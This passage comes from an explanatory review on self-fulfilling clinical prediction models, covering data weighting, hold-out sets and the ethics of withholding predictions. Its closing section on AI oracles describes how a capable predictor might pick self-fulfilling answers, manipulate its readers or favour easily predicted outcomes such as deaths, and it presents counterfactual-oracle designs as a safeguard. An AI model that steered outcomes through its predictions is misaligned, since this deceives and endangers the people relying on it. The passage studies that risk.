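Adjusting for a score accounts only for the severity that the score measures. Doctors may still have given up on patients who looked worse than their scores suggested. In *Long‐Term Survival, Burden of Disease, and Patient‐Centered Outcomes*, Mrochen, Sprügel and colleagues (2025) followed 1,022 fully treated patients at the same German hospital, after excluding 185 with early limits on care. They acknowledge that the remaining patients might have a better prognosis than others with equal scores.

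The original data contain a likely example. An absent eye reflex, a sign of damage to the brainstem, was the strongest predictor of an early decision to limit care, and the exclusion removed 75 of the 115 patients with this sign. The max-ICH score does not include the sign, perhaps because so few of the remaining patients had it. A doctor who uses the score for a patient without the reflex is therefore relying mainly on the outcomes of patients who had the reflex.

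Giving the excluded deaths full weight would also have been wrong. Sembill and colleagues closely matched 69 of the 112 with fully treated patients, and 35 of those matches survived, 13 of them with a favourable outcome. If the matching is sound, many of the excluded deaths were avoidable.

The exclusion also did not remove every decision to limit care. Doctors limited treatment after the first day for 44 of the 471 patients, and Sembill and colleagues kept those patients in. They argue that excluding these patients would be unreasonable because almost everyone who dies in a neurological intensive care unit has had treatment limited first. Giving a weight of 0 to every patient whose treatment was limited would have left them with hardly any hospital deaths to learn from.

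### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

Inverse-probability weighting is a well-established statistical method for correcting for missing cases. Each recorded case gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being recorded. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 50 crimes that a patrol could discover, and patrols discover 80% of them in one and 20% in the other. The police record 40 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 bring both totals back to 50.

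Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use this idea to repair a feedback loop. They model predictive policing as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood:

1. Each day, draw a ball, send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
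3. Repeat, so that neighbourhoods with more recorded crime get more patrols.

If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a split that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the officer would discover a crime on 10% of days in one and 11% in the other, the second neighbourhood eventually gets practically all the patrols, even though the true ratio is 10 to 11. With rates that close, this would happen extremely slowly, and early luck would matter more in any realistic period.

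Crimes that residents report are much like uninfluenced outcomes, because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues find that giving these reports more weight than discovered crimes weakens the runaway effect but does not eliminate it. Partial discounting has the same limitation in the hospital.

Their correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. When the officer finds a crime, the system ignores it with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's current share of the balls. If the first neighbourhood has a share a, the chance of adding a ball of each colour on a given day is:

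- first neighbourhood: a × 0.10 × (1 − a)
- second neighbourhood: (1 − a) × 0.11 × a

The ratio is 10 to 11 for any value of a, so the patrols settle at the ratio of the true rates. This is inverse-probability weighting done by random selection, because a crime in a heavily patrolled area is less likely to be counted. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* uses simulations with data from Oakland, California, to show that the correction works both in the urn and on a predictive policing algorithm.

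The correction works because patrols determine which crimes the police record and are assumed not to change how many take place. In intensive care, treatment decisions can change whether a patient dies but not whether the hospital records the death. Every death has a probability of 1 of entering the data, and so a weight of 1, which means inverse-probability weighting leaves the records unchanged. If doctors withdrew treatment from a patient who would have lived, the database contains a death, and reweighting cannot change it to a survival. The policing correction would fail for the same reason if patrols deterred crime.

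Discounting influenced outcomes entirely (w = 0) leaves the model to learn only from uninfluenced cases, which may not be typical. Inverse-probability weighting can still help correct for this. Suppose half of a hospital's 1,000 patients are severe cases with 4% survival under ordinary practice, and the other half are milder cases with 20% survival, for an average of 12%. Predictions were unavailable for 150 of the severe cases and 50 of the milder ones, and 16 of these 200 patients survived, or 8%. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of having no prediction, 1/0.3 for severe cases and 1/0.1 for milder ones, makes each group count as 500 patients, with 20 and 100 survivors, and brings the estimate back to 12%.

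This works only if the hospital recorded whatever made some patients more likely than others to go without a prediction, and if every kind of patient had some chance of going without one. Pagan and colleagues describe how the second condition can fail in speech recognition. Voice assistants understand non-native speakers less well, so those speakers stop using them, and the companies then collect training data only from native speakers. Weighting can't correct for this because there are no recordings of non-native speakers to weight. Similarly, an intensive care unit that displays a prediction for every patient with severe lung failure has no uninfluenced outcomes for those patients.

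## Measuring what the model can no longer learn

Prince and colleagues accept that discounting shrinks the pool of data a model can learn from. A developer can calculate how much the pool shrinks, but the standard formula does not show whether the remaining data give the right answer or which patients have dropped out of the data.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision as the weighted data. Most statisticians calculate it with a formula that Leslie Kish, a specialist in surveys, published in 1965:

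effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The invented hospital has 200 uninfluenced patients, each with a weight of 1, and 800 influenced patients, each with a weight of w. At w = 0.25, the weights add up to 200 + 200 = 400 and their squares add up to 200 + 50 = 250, so the effective sample size is 400² / 250 = 640. The effective sample size is 1,000 at w = 1 and 200 at w = 0.

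Kish's formula uses only the weights, so its result doesn't depend on what happened to the patients. With a weight of 0.25, it gives an effective sample size of 640, a loss of only 36% of the data instead of 80%. But a model trained with that weight predicts 7% survival, when the correct figure for ordinary practice is 12%.

*balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for correcting biased samples, notes that the formula also assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Discounting breaks that assumption because the patients with low weights died more often. The formula is only modestly off here. An effective sample of 640 implies a random error of 1.0 percentage point, and the actual random error is 1.2.

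### Why a large sample can still be wrong

Vaccination surveys show that large samples can give wrong answers. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose, and found that a survey with about 250,000 responses a week could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, while one with 2,700 was off by 14. More responses from the same unrepresentative group reduce only the random error, which makes a wrong estimate look more certain.

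Influenced outcomes have the same effect on a hospital's model. To compare weights fairly, a developer has to combine two errors. Bias is the distance between the correct figure and the average estimate, and random error is the typical scatter of the estimate around its own average. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For w = 0.25, taking 12% survival as the target:

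- bias: 12 − 7 = 5 points
- random error: √(200 × 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.25² × 800 × 0.02 × 0.98) / 400 = 1.2 points
- typical error: √(5² + 1.2²) = 5.1 points

| Weight | Effective sample size | Bias | Random error | Typical error | Uninfluenced patients giving the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 640 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 40 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 200 |

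The last column uses the version of effective sample size in *Missing data as data*, which counts bias as well as random error. On that measure, all 1,000 records at full weight are worth about as much as 16 uninfluenced patients, so the developer would gain a lot of accuracy by excluding 800 of the records.

### When few uninfluenced cases remain

The result changes if doctors see a prediction for almost everyone, leaving only 10 of the 1,000 cases uninfluenced. A unit of this size would get roughly that many uninfluenced cases from a year of server failures.

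| Weight | Effective sample size | Bias | Random error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Exclusion is now the worst of the three. Its estimate is right on average, but any one hospital has a 28% chance that none of its ten patients survived, and the model then predicts 0% survival. Giving the 990 influenced cases a weight of 0.01 makes the estimate more stable but pulls it halfway towards 2%.

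*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) covers the general problem of combining a noisy estimate that is right on average with a precise one that may be biased. If the two estimates are independent, its formula for the best mix is equivalent to the formula given earlier for the best weight. The influenced cases should get 5% of the total weight when there are 200 uninfluenced cases, and 51% when there are 10.

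The best weight per patient is nearly the same in the two situations (0.013 and 0.011), but the benefit differs greatly. With 200 uninfluenced cases, the best weight lowers the typical error only from 2.30 points to 2.24. With 10, it lowers the error from 10.3 points to 7.2. Partial discounting is therefore useful mainly when uninfluenced cases are scarce.

The hospital still does not know the bias. Oberst and colleagues show that, for independent estimates, measuring the bias is at least as hard as measuring the target itself. With 10 uninfluenced cases, the measured gap between the groups has a random error of about 10 points, which is as large as the gap.

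A developer could put the measured gap into the formula anyway, a method that did relatively well in Oberst and colleagues' simulations. At the invented hospital, its typical error would be about 9.2 points with 10 uninfluenced cases, better than exclusion but well above the ideal 7.2. The method fails worst if none of those 10 patients survived. Their outcomes then show no variation, so it treats them as free of random error, relies on them entirely and predicts 0% survival. With 200 uninfluenced cases, the typical error would be about 2.4 points, slightly worse than excluding the influenced cases.

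No method of combining the two estimates beats the unbiased one at every level of bias. Biases are most dangerous when they are big enough to add error but too small to detect reliably. In one simulation, most methods did worst when the bias was three to five times the random error of the unbiased estimate. The invented hospital's 10-point gap is in that range, at 4.3 times the random error from its 200 uninfluenced cases.

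Underestimating the bias adds more error than overestimating it. Suppose the hospital with 200 uninfluenced cases assumes a gap of 2 points and sets the weight at 0.26. If the gap is really 10 points, its typical error will be 5.2 points, compared with 2.2 with the right guess. If it assumes 10 points and the gap is really 2, the error will be 2.2 points instead of 1.6. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a weight near 0, unless there are hardly any uninfluenced cases.

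These calculations also call for caution because they treat an estimate that is 5 points too high as no worse than one that is 5 points too low. In a self-fulfilling loop, influenced outcomes always pull predicted survival down, whereas random error from a small sample can go either way. Doctors who act on the lower predictions withdraw treatment from more patients.

### Losses that an average hides

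The invented patients so far have all been alike. In a real unit, discounting removes far more information about some patients than about others, and it often removes the most about those for whom the prediction matters most.

Suppose a hospital has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk patients, and its software works partly as an alarm, displaying a prediction for 25% of the low-risk patients and 95% of the high-risk ones. Excluding influenced outcomes leaves 600 low-risk cases and 10 high-risk ones. The effective sample size is therefore 610, an overall loss of 39%. But the loss among high-risk patients is 95%, and these are the patients whose doctors are considering whether to stop treatment.

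Developers should therefore calculate the effective sample size for each group. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives an example from a different kind of analysis, in which weighting kept almost 98% of the effective sample in the treated group but only 48% in the control group. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) warns that the group figures may not add up to the overall one. At the invented hospital with w = 0.25, the two groups have effective sizes of 200 and 800, but the combined figure is 640.

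Rare conditions are the first to disappear from the uninfluenced data. If one patient in five has no prediction on display, a condition that affects 50 patients a year will leave about ten uninfluenced cases. A condition that affects five will leave one on average, and has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of leaving none. The model will still produce a prediction for such patients, but only by assuming that they resemble others. Severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, is the kind of combination that could disappear in this way.

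A good overall score can hide these gaps. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* describes models trained on 1 to 24 months of records and tested on the following year. Cutting the training data from 24 months to 12 lowered the AUC by less than 1%, and using a single month lowered it by 5% to 8%. A large hospital might therefore discard many influenced outcomes with little effect on its model's overall score. But dropping whole months leaves every common type of patient in the data, whereas dropping influenced cases may remove nearly all the patients of one type. If there are few such patients, the AUC for the whole hospital will hardly change.

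#### Old data

Uninfluenced cases also lose value with time, especially if they all date from before the model's launch. Suppose better treatment raises survival under ordinary practice by one percentage point a year, and the hospital keeps training on its 200 cases from before the launch. After three years the estimate is 3 points too low, which is more than the random error of 2.3 points. After five years the typical error is 5.5 points, about as bad as using a weight of 0.25 at the start. Like the self-fulfilling error, this one makes the model underestimate survival.

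A small supply of new cases that the model's decisions did not influence helps, but recent cases are few, and adding older ones makes the data less current. With 20 such cases a year, an estimate from the latest year alone has a random error of about 7 points. Pooling the last five years gives a typical error of about 3.8 points. Going back further increases the error because the oldest cases are too out of date.

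Balcarcel and colleagues argue that even a model proven to help patients needs continual updating, because patients and clinical practice change. Excluding outcomes the model influenced makes this updating harder, because the evidence about new treatments is in the newest records, and the model has influenced most of the records made since its launch.

#### No uninfluenced cases at all

If doctors see a prediction for every patient, the weight cancels out for the whole hospital, as it did for the new kind of patient who appeared only among the influenced cases. Kish's formula would not detect this. As *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the effective sample size unchanged, so if all 1,000 cases had a weight of 0.01, it would still be 1,000.

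Successful products tend to end up in this situation. The large data sets that Prince and colleagues hope for would not help then, because a large database from hospitals that all show doctors a prediction contains no more uninfluenced cases than a small one.

### The trade-off between changing outcomes and learning from them

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a general version of this problem: how badly a model can do on a whole population after training on a sample in which some people have reacted to its predictions. They find that the more a model changes the data, the weaker the guarantee that what it learns from that data will hold elsewhere.

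The theory does not require anyone to know how people react, but it relies on much the same assumptions as the convergence result in *Performative Prediction*. Developers can check the assumptions about the measure of error, since they choose that measure. The assumption that the data change only gradually is harder to defend in a hospital that uses cut-offs.

The main result is an upper limit on how far the retrained model's error can exceed that of the best model of the same type, when both are measured on the original population. The limit has three parts. The first comes from random error in the original sample, and the second from the model's flexibility, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample. Both shrink as the sample grows. The third depends on the share of records that changed in response to predictions, and a larger sample reduces it only if that share falls.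 It also grows with the number of retrainings, exponentially if the response to the model is strong enough.

This worst-case limit is loose because it assumes that every changed record changed as much as it could. The worst case is also an odd one, in which people in the sample fulfil the predictions and people in the wider population defy them, so the model looks most accurate on the sample it learned from and fails elsewhere.

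#### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limit with German employment records. Job centres in many countries predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at high risk. If the training works, this creates a self-defeating loop. The researchers followed 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic.

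From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's log loss in the population would exceed its log loss on the training data by at most about 0.3. For comparison, predicting 50% for everybody gives a log loss of 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the 3% of records that changed, because the limit depends on the square root of that share, which is 17%. The exact figure is doubtful, because putting the constants from the paper's appendix into its formula seems to give a limit of nearly 1.

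The 1,816 changes also do not measure the effect of predictions, because the records do not show what any model predicted and some of these people's details would have changed anyway. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration and say that a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable.

In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who got training found work. The upper limit on the gap between error in the population and error in the sample rose as more people got training. They conclude that the predictions become less reliable, but a rising limit shows only that the guarantee gets weaker, and the actual error could have stayed the same.

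#### What distorted samples are good for

The theory supports two pieces of advice, and simple discounting fits only the first, which is to make predictions with the initial model, trained before anyone reacted. That model has the tightest guarantee of any version, and using it agrees with giving influenced outcomes a weight of 0. However, the theory attributes all change in the data to the model and earlier data. It leaves out new treatments and other outside causes, so a hospital that followed this advice for ten years would be using a model that missed ten years of those changes.

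The second is to keep the distorted samples and use them to estimate how strongly the population will react. If 2%, 3% and 7% of records changed in three successive rounds, a developer who looked only at the worst round would have to plan for a reaction of at least 7%. Pooling all three lowers the estimate to about 4% and tightens the guarantee. This gives the developer a better idea of how far to trust the predictions, though it does not improve them.

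Influenced outcomes are good evidence about the model's influence, even though discounting treats them as poor evidence about patients. The invented hospital also needs them to measure that influence. From its 800 influenced cases, it estimates that survival after a displayed prediction is 2%, give or take half a point. Without that estimate, it could not calculate the gap that determines the best weight. Developers should therefore store influenced outcomes even if they never train on them.

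This advice is harder to apply in intensive care than in the job centre, because the theory assumes that someone can count the records that changed. A navigation company, another of Rodemann and colleagues' examples, can see which drivers took a different route, but a hospital cannot see which of its dead patients would have lived. It can only estimate their number by comparing influenced outcomes with uninfluenced ones. Rodemann and colleagues note that control groups are often unavailable once an institution uses a model everywhere, so a hospital that wants one usually has to plan for it.

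## Keeping some cases free of the model's influence

A hospital that shows doctors a prediction for every patient will run out of uninfluenced cases, apart from the few that accidents such as server outages supply. It can create more on purpose by withholding the predictions for a random sample of patients, known as a hold-out set. (This is not a test set, because its outcomes will train the next version of the model.) The procedure has four steps:

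1. At a fixed point, such as 24 hours after admission, the software gives each patient a set chance of being held out, for example one in five.
2. It stores a prediction for everyone but displays none for the held-out patients.
3. Doctors treat the held-out patients by ordinary practice, with every treatment still available.
4. The developer trains the next version on the held-out patients only.

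Held-out patients are recent, and because they are chosen at random, they are on average as ill as the rest. At the hypothetical hospital, their survival rate would be 12%, the rate under ordinary practice, rather than the 20% rate with treatment.

Patients who had a prediction but went untreated can't replace a group whose predictions were withheld, even though their outcomes look untouched by the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Even without the score, doctors give some women aspirin. Suppose that one type of patient has a 10% risk without aspirin and 6.3% with it, and that doctors without the score would treat 40% of them. The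 risk without the model is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 6.3%, or 8.5%. Women who had a score and took no aspirin would show a risk of 10% if they were typical. They probably aren't, because doctors will have given aspirin to the women who worried them most, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount. In intensive care, the untreated group would be useless because every patient in it died.

### How many people to hold out

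People in the hold-out set lose whatever benefit the prediction would have brought them. If there are too few of them, the next model will be inaccurate and everyone else will suffer for it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the number of people the hospital will see before the next update, and n is the number it holds out. The hospital chooses a quantity to minimise, such as deaths or cases of disease. k₁ is the average of that quantity for people without a score, and k₂(n) is the average for people whose doctors have a score trained on n people. The learning curve shows how k₂ falls as n grows, usually steeply at first and then more slowly.

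The held-out group has a single best size if four conditions hold. The care its members receive must not depend on the size of the group. More training data must always make the score more useful, with diminishing returns. A well-trained score must be better than no score, and a score trained on very little data must be worse than no score.

In an invented example with a million people, each person held out faces an extra risk of 1 in 100, and each of the others faces an extra risk of 1/n because the model is imperfect.

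| Held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 199 | 249 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 49 | 249 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |

The best size for the hold-out set is 10,000. Holding out 20,000 would add 50 cases, while holding out only 1,000 would add 810, so it is safer to hold out too many than too few, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise. With this learning curve, the best size grows as the square root of N. Four million people would need a hold-out set of 20,000, or 0.5% of them, while a single unit with 1,000 patients would need about 316, or nearly a third. Small hospitals therefore have a strong reason to pool their held-out cases, provided that their patients and practices are similar.

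#### The pre-eclampsia example

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume a population of 5 million, 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest estimated risk. If doctors chose the 10% without the score, they would include only about a fifth of the women who develop pre-eclampsia.

The best hold-out set has 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of the learning curve, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The two sizes differ by about 3,000 women but the expected cases by only eight, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommended a set of around 10,000 in the final version, published in 2025.

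Without the score, the 2023 figures imply between 8,800 and 9,400 cases, depending on which of the paper's two estimates of k₁ is right. Holding out the 10,271 women would therefore lead to roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among them, while the score would prevent several hundred among the others. These numbers are only illustrative. The original ASPRE data were unavailable, so the learning curve comes from synthetic data. The calculation also seems to treat aspirin as cutting risk to 37% of its untreated level, although the figure in the text is 63%, which would make the score look more useful than it is.

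#### Comparison with other ways of updating

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare hold-out sets with never updating the model and with naive retraining. They measure each policy's loss relative to having perfect knowledge of the risk people would face without the model. If the population grows a thousandfold, the loss from never updating or from naive retraining grows at least about a thousandfold, because the error affects every person and more data will not remove it.

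With a hold-out set, the cost can grow more slowly, in proportion to N to the power 2/3. If N grows a thousandfold, the cost then grows about a hundredfold, but this requires updating the model ten times as often and holding out ten times as many people for each update. If updates follow a fixed timetable, the model goes out of date between them and the cost again grows in proportion to N, although it stays close to the lowest that timetable allows. Frequent updates may be impractical where regulators must approve each one, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say is the case in the European Union.

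The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The risk without the model changes over time, and does so gradually. If it never changed, keeping the old model would be the better choice.
- The model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- The harm from using a model is proportional to its squared error, so that no model does better than one that predicts the risk without the model exactly.
- Acting on that exact prediction makes the outcome less likely.

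The claim that nothing else can compete also assumes that hospitals lack usable records of what doctors did in response to the score.

A self-fulfilling model violates the last assumption in the list. At the invented hospital, when doctors withdrew treatment with a probability equal to the predicted risk, showing them the correct predicted risk of 88% raised the risk of death to 97.6%, so the benefit of a perfect prediction was minus 9.6 percentage points. If the hospital wants to minimise deaths, the formula's best hold-out set is all the patients, which means switching the model off.

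A hospital might count as harm not only deaths but also weeks of painful treatment that could not have worked. A prediction that spared patients those weeks could be worth showing. The best size of the hold-out set would then depend on how the hospital weighs such treatment against lost lives, which is not a statistical question.

### The ethics of withholding a prediction

The case for withholding the model's output from some people is that a badly updated model harms everyone else. In an example that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call somewhat exaggerated, a score leads doctors to give aspirin to nearly all of a group with a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia, which cuts the risk to 2%. A naive update then falsely reassures the doctors, and the risk rises to 70%, higher than if the score had never existed.

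The case against withholding a model from some patients is that a doctor owes each patient the best available care. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), several of whom also wrote the hold-out proposal, accept in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that random withholding may breach this duty to the individual even if it serves patients as a whole. They also reject the usual defence of randomised trials here, that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, because doctors do know once a model has proved useful and have little reason to use it on anyone before then.

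Consent does not resolve the conflict. According to Chislett and colleagues, a UK hospital needs no consent to use a prediction model and does not necessarily need it to train one on patient records, but it may need consent to deliberately withhold a prediction. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but produce an unrepresentative sample. In intensive care, the families most willing to go without a prognosis might be those most determined to continue treatment. Many of the patients could not consent themselves. Storing a prediction without showing it could also be dishonest, because a family might reasonably expect to be told.

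Chislett and colleagues think the ethics of a hold-out set, a group of cases for which the model's scores are withheld, depend on the model. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency admission to hospital within a year. General practitioners treat its score as one factor among many, so withholding it probably does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may have little time to act. Chislett and colleagues would consider a hold-out set for this model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

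Like the sepsis model, a model that predicts death in intensive care is used on vulnerable patients when the stakes are immediate. But a sepsis alert prompts treatment, while a prediction of death may lead doctors to stop it. Chislett and colleagues' objection depends on the assumption that patients generally benefit from a more accurate model. At the invented hospital, 12% of patients survive without a displayed prediction and 2% with one, so being held out protects patients, and showing predictions for the others is what needs an ethical justification. A real model could also save patients by correcting doctors who are too pessimistic. Until someone measures which effect is larger, nobody knows which group is better off, so the usual defence of a randomised trial applies here.

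#### When to stop

A hospital should set stopping rules before it begins holding patients out, though Chislett and colleagues propose none. It should stop withholding predictions if held-out patients do clearly worse than the others. If they do clearly better, it should stop showing predictions to anyone, which will leave every later patient free of the model's direct influence. It should also stop holding patients out once it has enough cases for the next version of the model, since continuing may harm patients for little gain.

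After half a year, the invented hospital could expect 12 survivors among 100 held-out patients and 8 among the other 400. That gap in survival rates is about three times its standard error, so the hospital would not have to wait long to detect it. But repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the model made no difference and the hospital tested for an effect ten times at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 19% chance of finding one anyway. It therefore needs a stricter threshold for each check.

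### Other ways to randomise

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each doctor only to held-out patients or only to the rest, so that doctors don't apply what they learn from the model to held-out patients. A hospital could also randomise whole wards, or a health service could randomise whole hospitals, as Witsch and colleagues recommended for measuring a model's effect. Chislett and colleagues see an ethical advantage in this, because everyone in the same place gets the same care, although patients' care then depends on where they are treated.

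Holding out whole wards also provides less information per patient, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. Suppose five held-out wards have 200 patients each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between wards. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so the 1,000 patients provide roughly as much information as 200 independent ones. Spreading the hold-out over more wards, with fewer patients in each, would recover much of the lost information.

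In a staggered roll-out, every site eventually gets the model, in random order. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial that introduced a model for predicting emergency admissions into Welsh primary care this way. A staggered roll-out may be easier to defend than a permanent hold-out set, because no site goes without the model for long and few organisations can launch everywhere at once anyway. The sites still waiting provide uninfluenced cases, but only until the last site starts, so a staggered roll-out can support the first one or two retrainings but not much later ones. The analysis also has to allow for changes over time, since uninfluenced cases come mostly from the early months.

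A hospital could instead randomise only near a decision threshold. In the earlier ECMO example, where the cut-off was 10% predicted survival, the hospital might randomly withhold predictions only for patients between 5% and 15%, where a small error in the model can change the decision and its advice is least reliable. The weakness of this design is that the model's own predictions determine who is near the threshold. The ECMO patients whose predicted survival fell from 9% to 0% would drop out of the range. The hospital would then show all their predictions and get no new uninfluenced outcomes to correct the mistake.

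The remedy is to give every patient at least a small chance of being held out. Suppose 200 patients are near the threshold and 800 are not, and the hospital holds out half of the first group and 5% of the second. It gets 100 uninfluenced cases from the first group, each with a weight of 2, and 40 from the second, each with a weight of 20. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size for the whole hospital is only 61, but for decisions about patients near the threshold it is still 100, because those cases all have the same weight.

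#### Loans granted at random

Some lenders have approved loans without using their model to get repayment records they would otherwise lack. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. Of 59,593 applications, it granted 1,967 (3.3%) without scoring them. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the usual way.

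The extra defaults cost money, but the random sample showed how misleading the ordinary records were. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used randomly approved loans from the same lender, by then called Monedo, to check scoring models trained on accepted customers. A standard model had an AUC of about 0.80 on the random sample. Estimates of the AUC based only on accepted customers were typically wrong by 0.12 and tended to be too high. Several methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved made the model worse, and the best method tested raised its AUC only to 0.82.

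The equivalent in intensive care would be to continue treatment for a random sample of the patients from whom doctors wanted to withdraw it. This would measure the 20% survival rate with treatment, which withholding predictions cannot do. It would also mean keeping people on life support against medical advice, and perhaps against their families' wishes, to collect better data. A hospital has no way to compensate these patients that is comparable to a lender writing off a bad loan.

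### Oracles that learn only from unread answers

Researchers in AI safety arrived at a similar design because of a different concern. An "oracle" in their sense is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. If it earns a reward whenever its answer turns out to be right, a capable enough oracle might choose answers that make themselves come true, or that manipulate the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

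1. The oracle gives an answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.

The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This prediction corresponds to the risk without the model, and the cases where the answer is hidden correspond to the hold-out set. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the effect by tracing which events can influence the reward. What happens after people read an answer cannot affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world through its readers. A hold-out set is useful for a hospital's model even if the model has no such incentive.

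Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was hidden. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it never took its own effect into account. If it had learned from published predictions, its prediction for that company would have settled at 10.5 after repeated retraining, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

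The design has practical limits that hospitals share. An oracle can predict whether a treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People must also not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, just as a held-out patient's doctor should not turn to a chatbot. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design that hides no real answers, in which the oracle simulates the hidden case in its own model of the world. A hospital can't do that, because it needs to find out how patients fare without the prediction.

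*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers future language models that predict the world in general. Training on historical data would neither reward nor penalise such a model for taking its own influence into account. If it did so, and chose the predictions most likely to be accurate, it might forecast a stock market fall that its readers then caused by selling. It might also favour outcomes that are easy to predict, and the paper points out that dead people are more predictable than living ones. The "optimal" model in the self-fulfilling hospital loop, which predicts certain death, is a simple example of this.

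Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control. They prefer that people commit in advance to ignoring some answers at random, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed. They remain pessimistic, because other AI systems may predict the answer and act on it. They conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

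Even if all this works, the answer doesn't account for what people will do after reading it. That is desirable in a warning, since people forecast disasters to get others to prevent them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it. A model trained on the invented hospital's held-out patients has this flaw, because its prediction of 88% is too low once doctors have seen it.

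Heitzig would let the oracle's answers influence outcomes but have it report a range, calculated by a fixed rule so that it cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the risk if the oracle gave no answer to the value at which repeated predictions would settle. In the first self-fulfilling loop, where doctors treated everyone before the model was introduced, the range would be 80% to 100%, provided that doctors responded to ranges much as they do to single numbers. A family could then see that up to 20 percentage points of the risk came from how doctors respond to the prediction.

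## Using influenced outcomes by accounting for the treatment given

A developer can estimate the chance of survival if treatment continues by keeping every case, recording which treatment each patient received, and estimating the outcome separately for each treatment. Neither discounting nor training on held-out patients gives this estimate. The method is the main alternative to discounting, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend it as a way to prevent feedback loops in intensive care.

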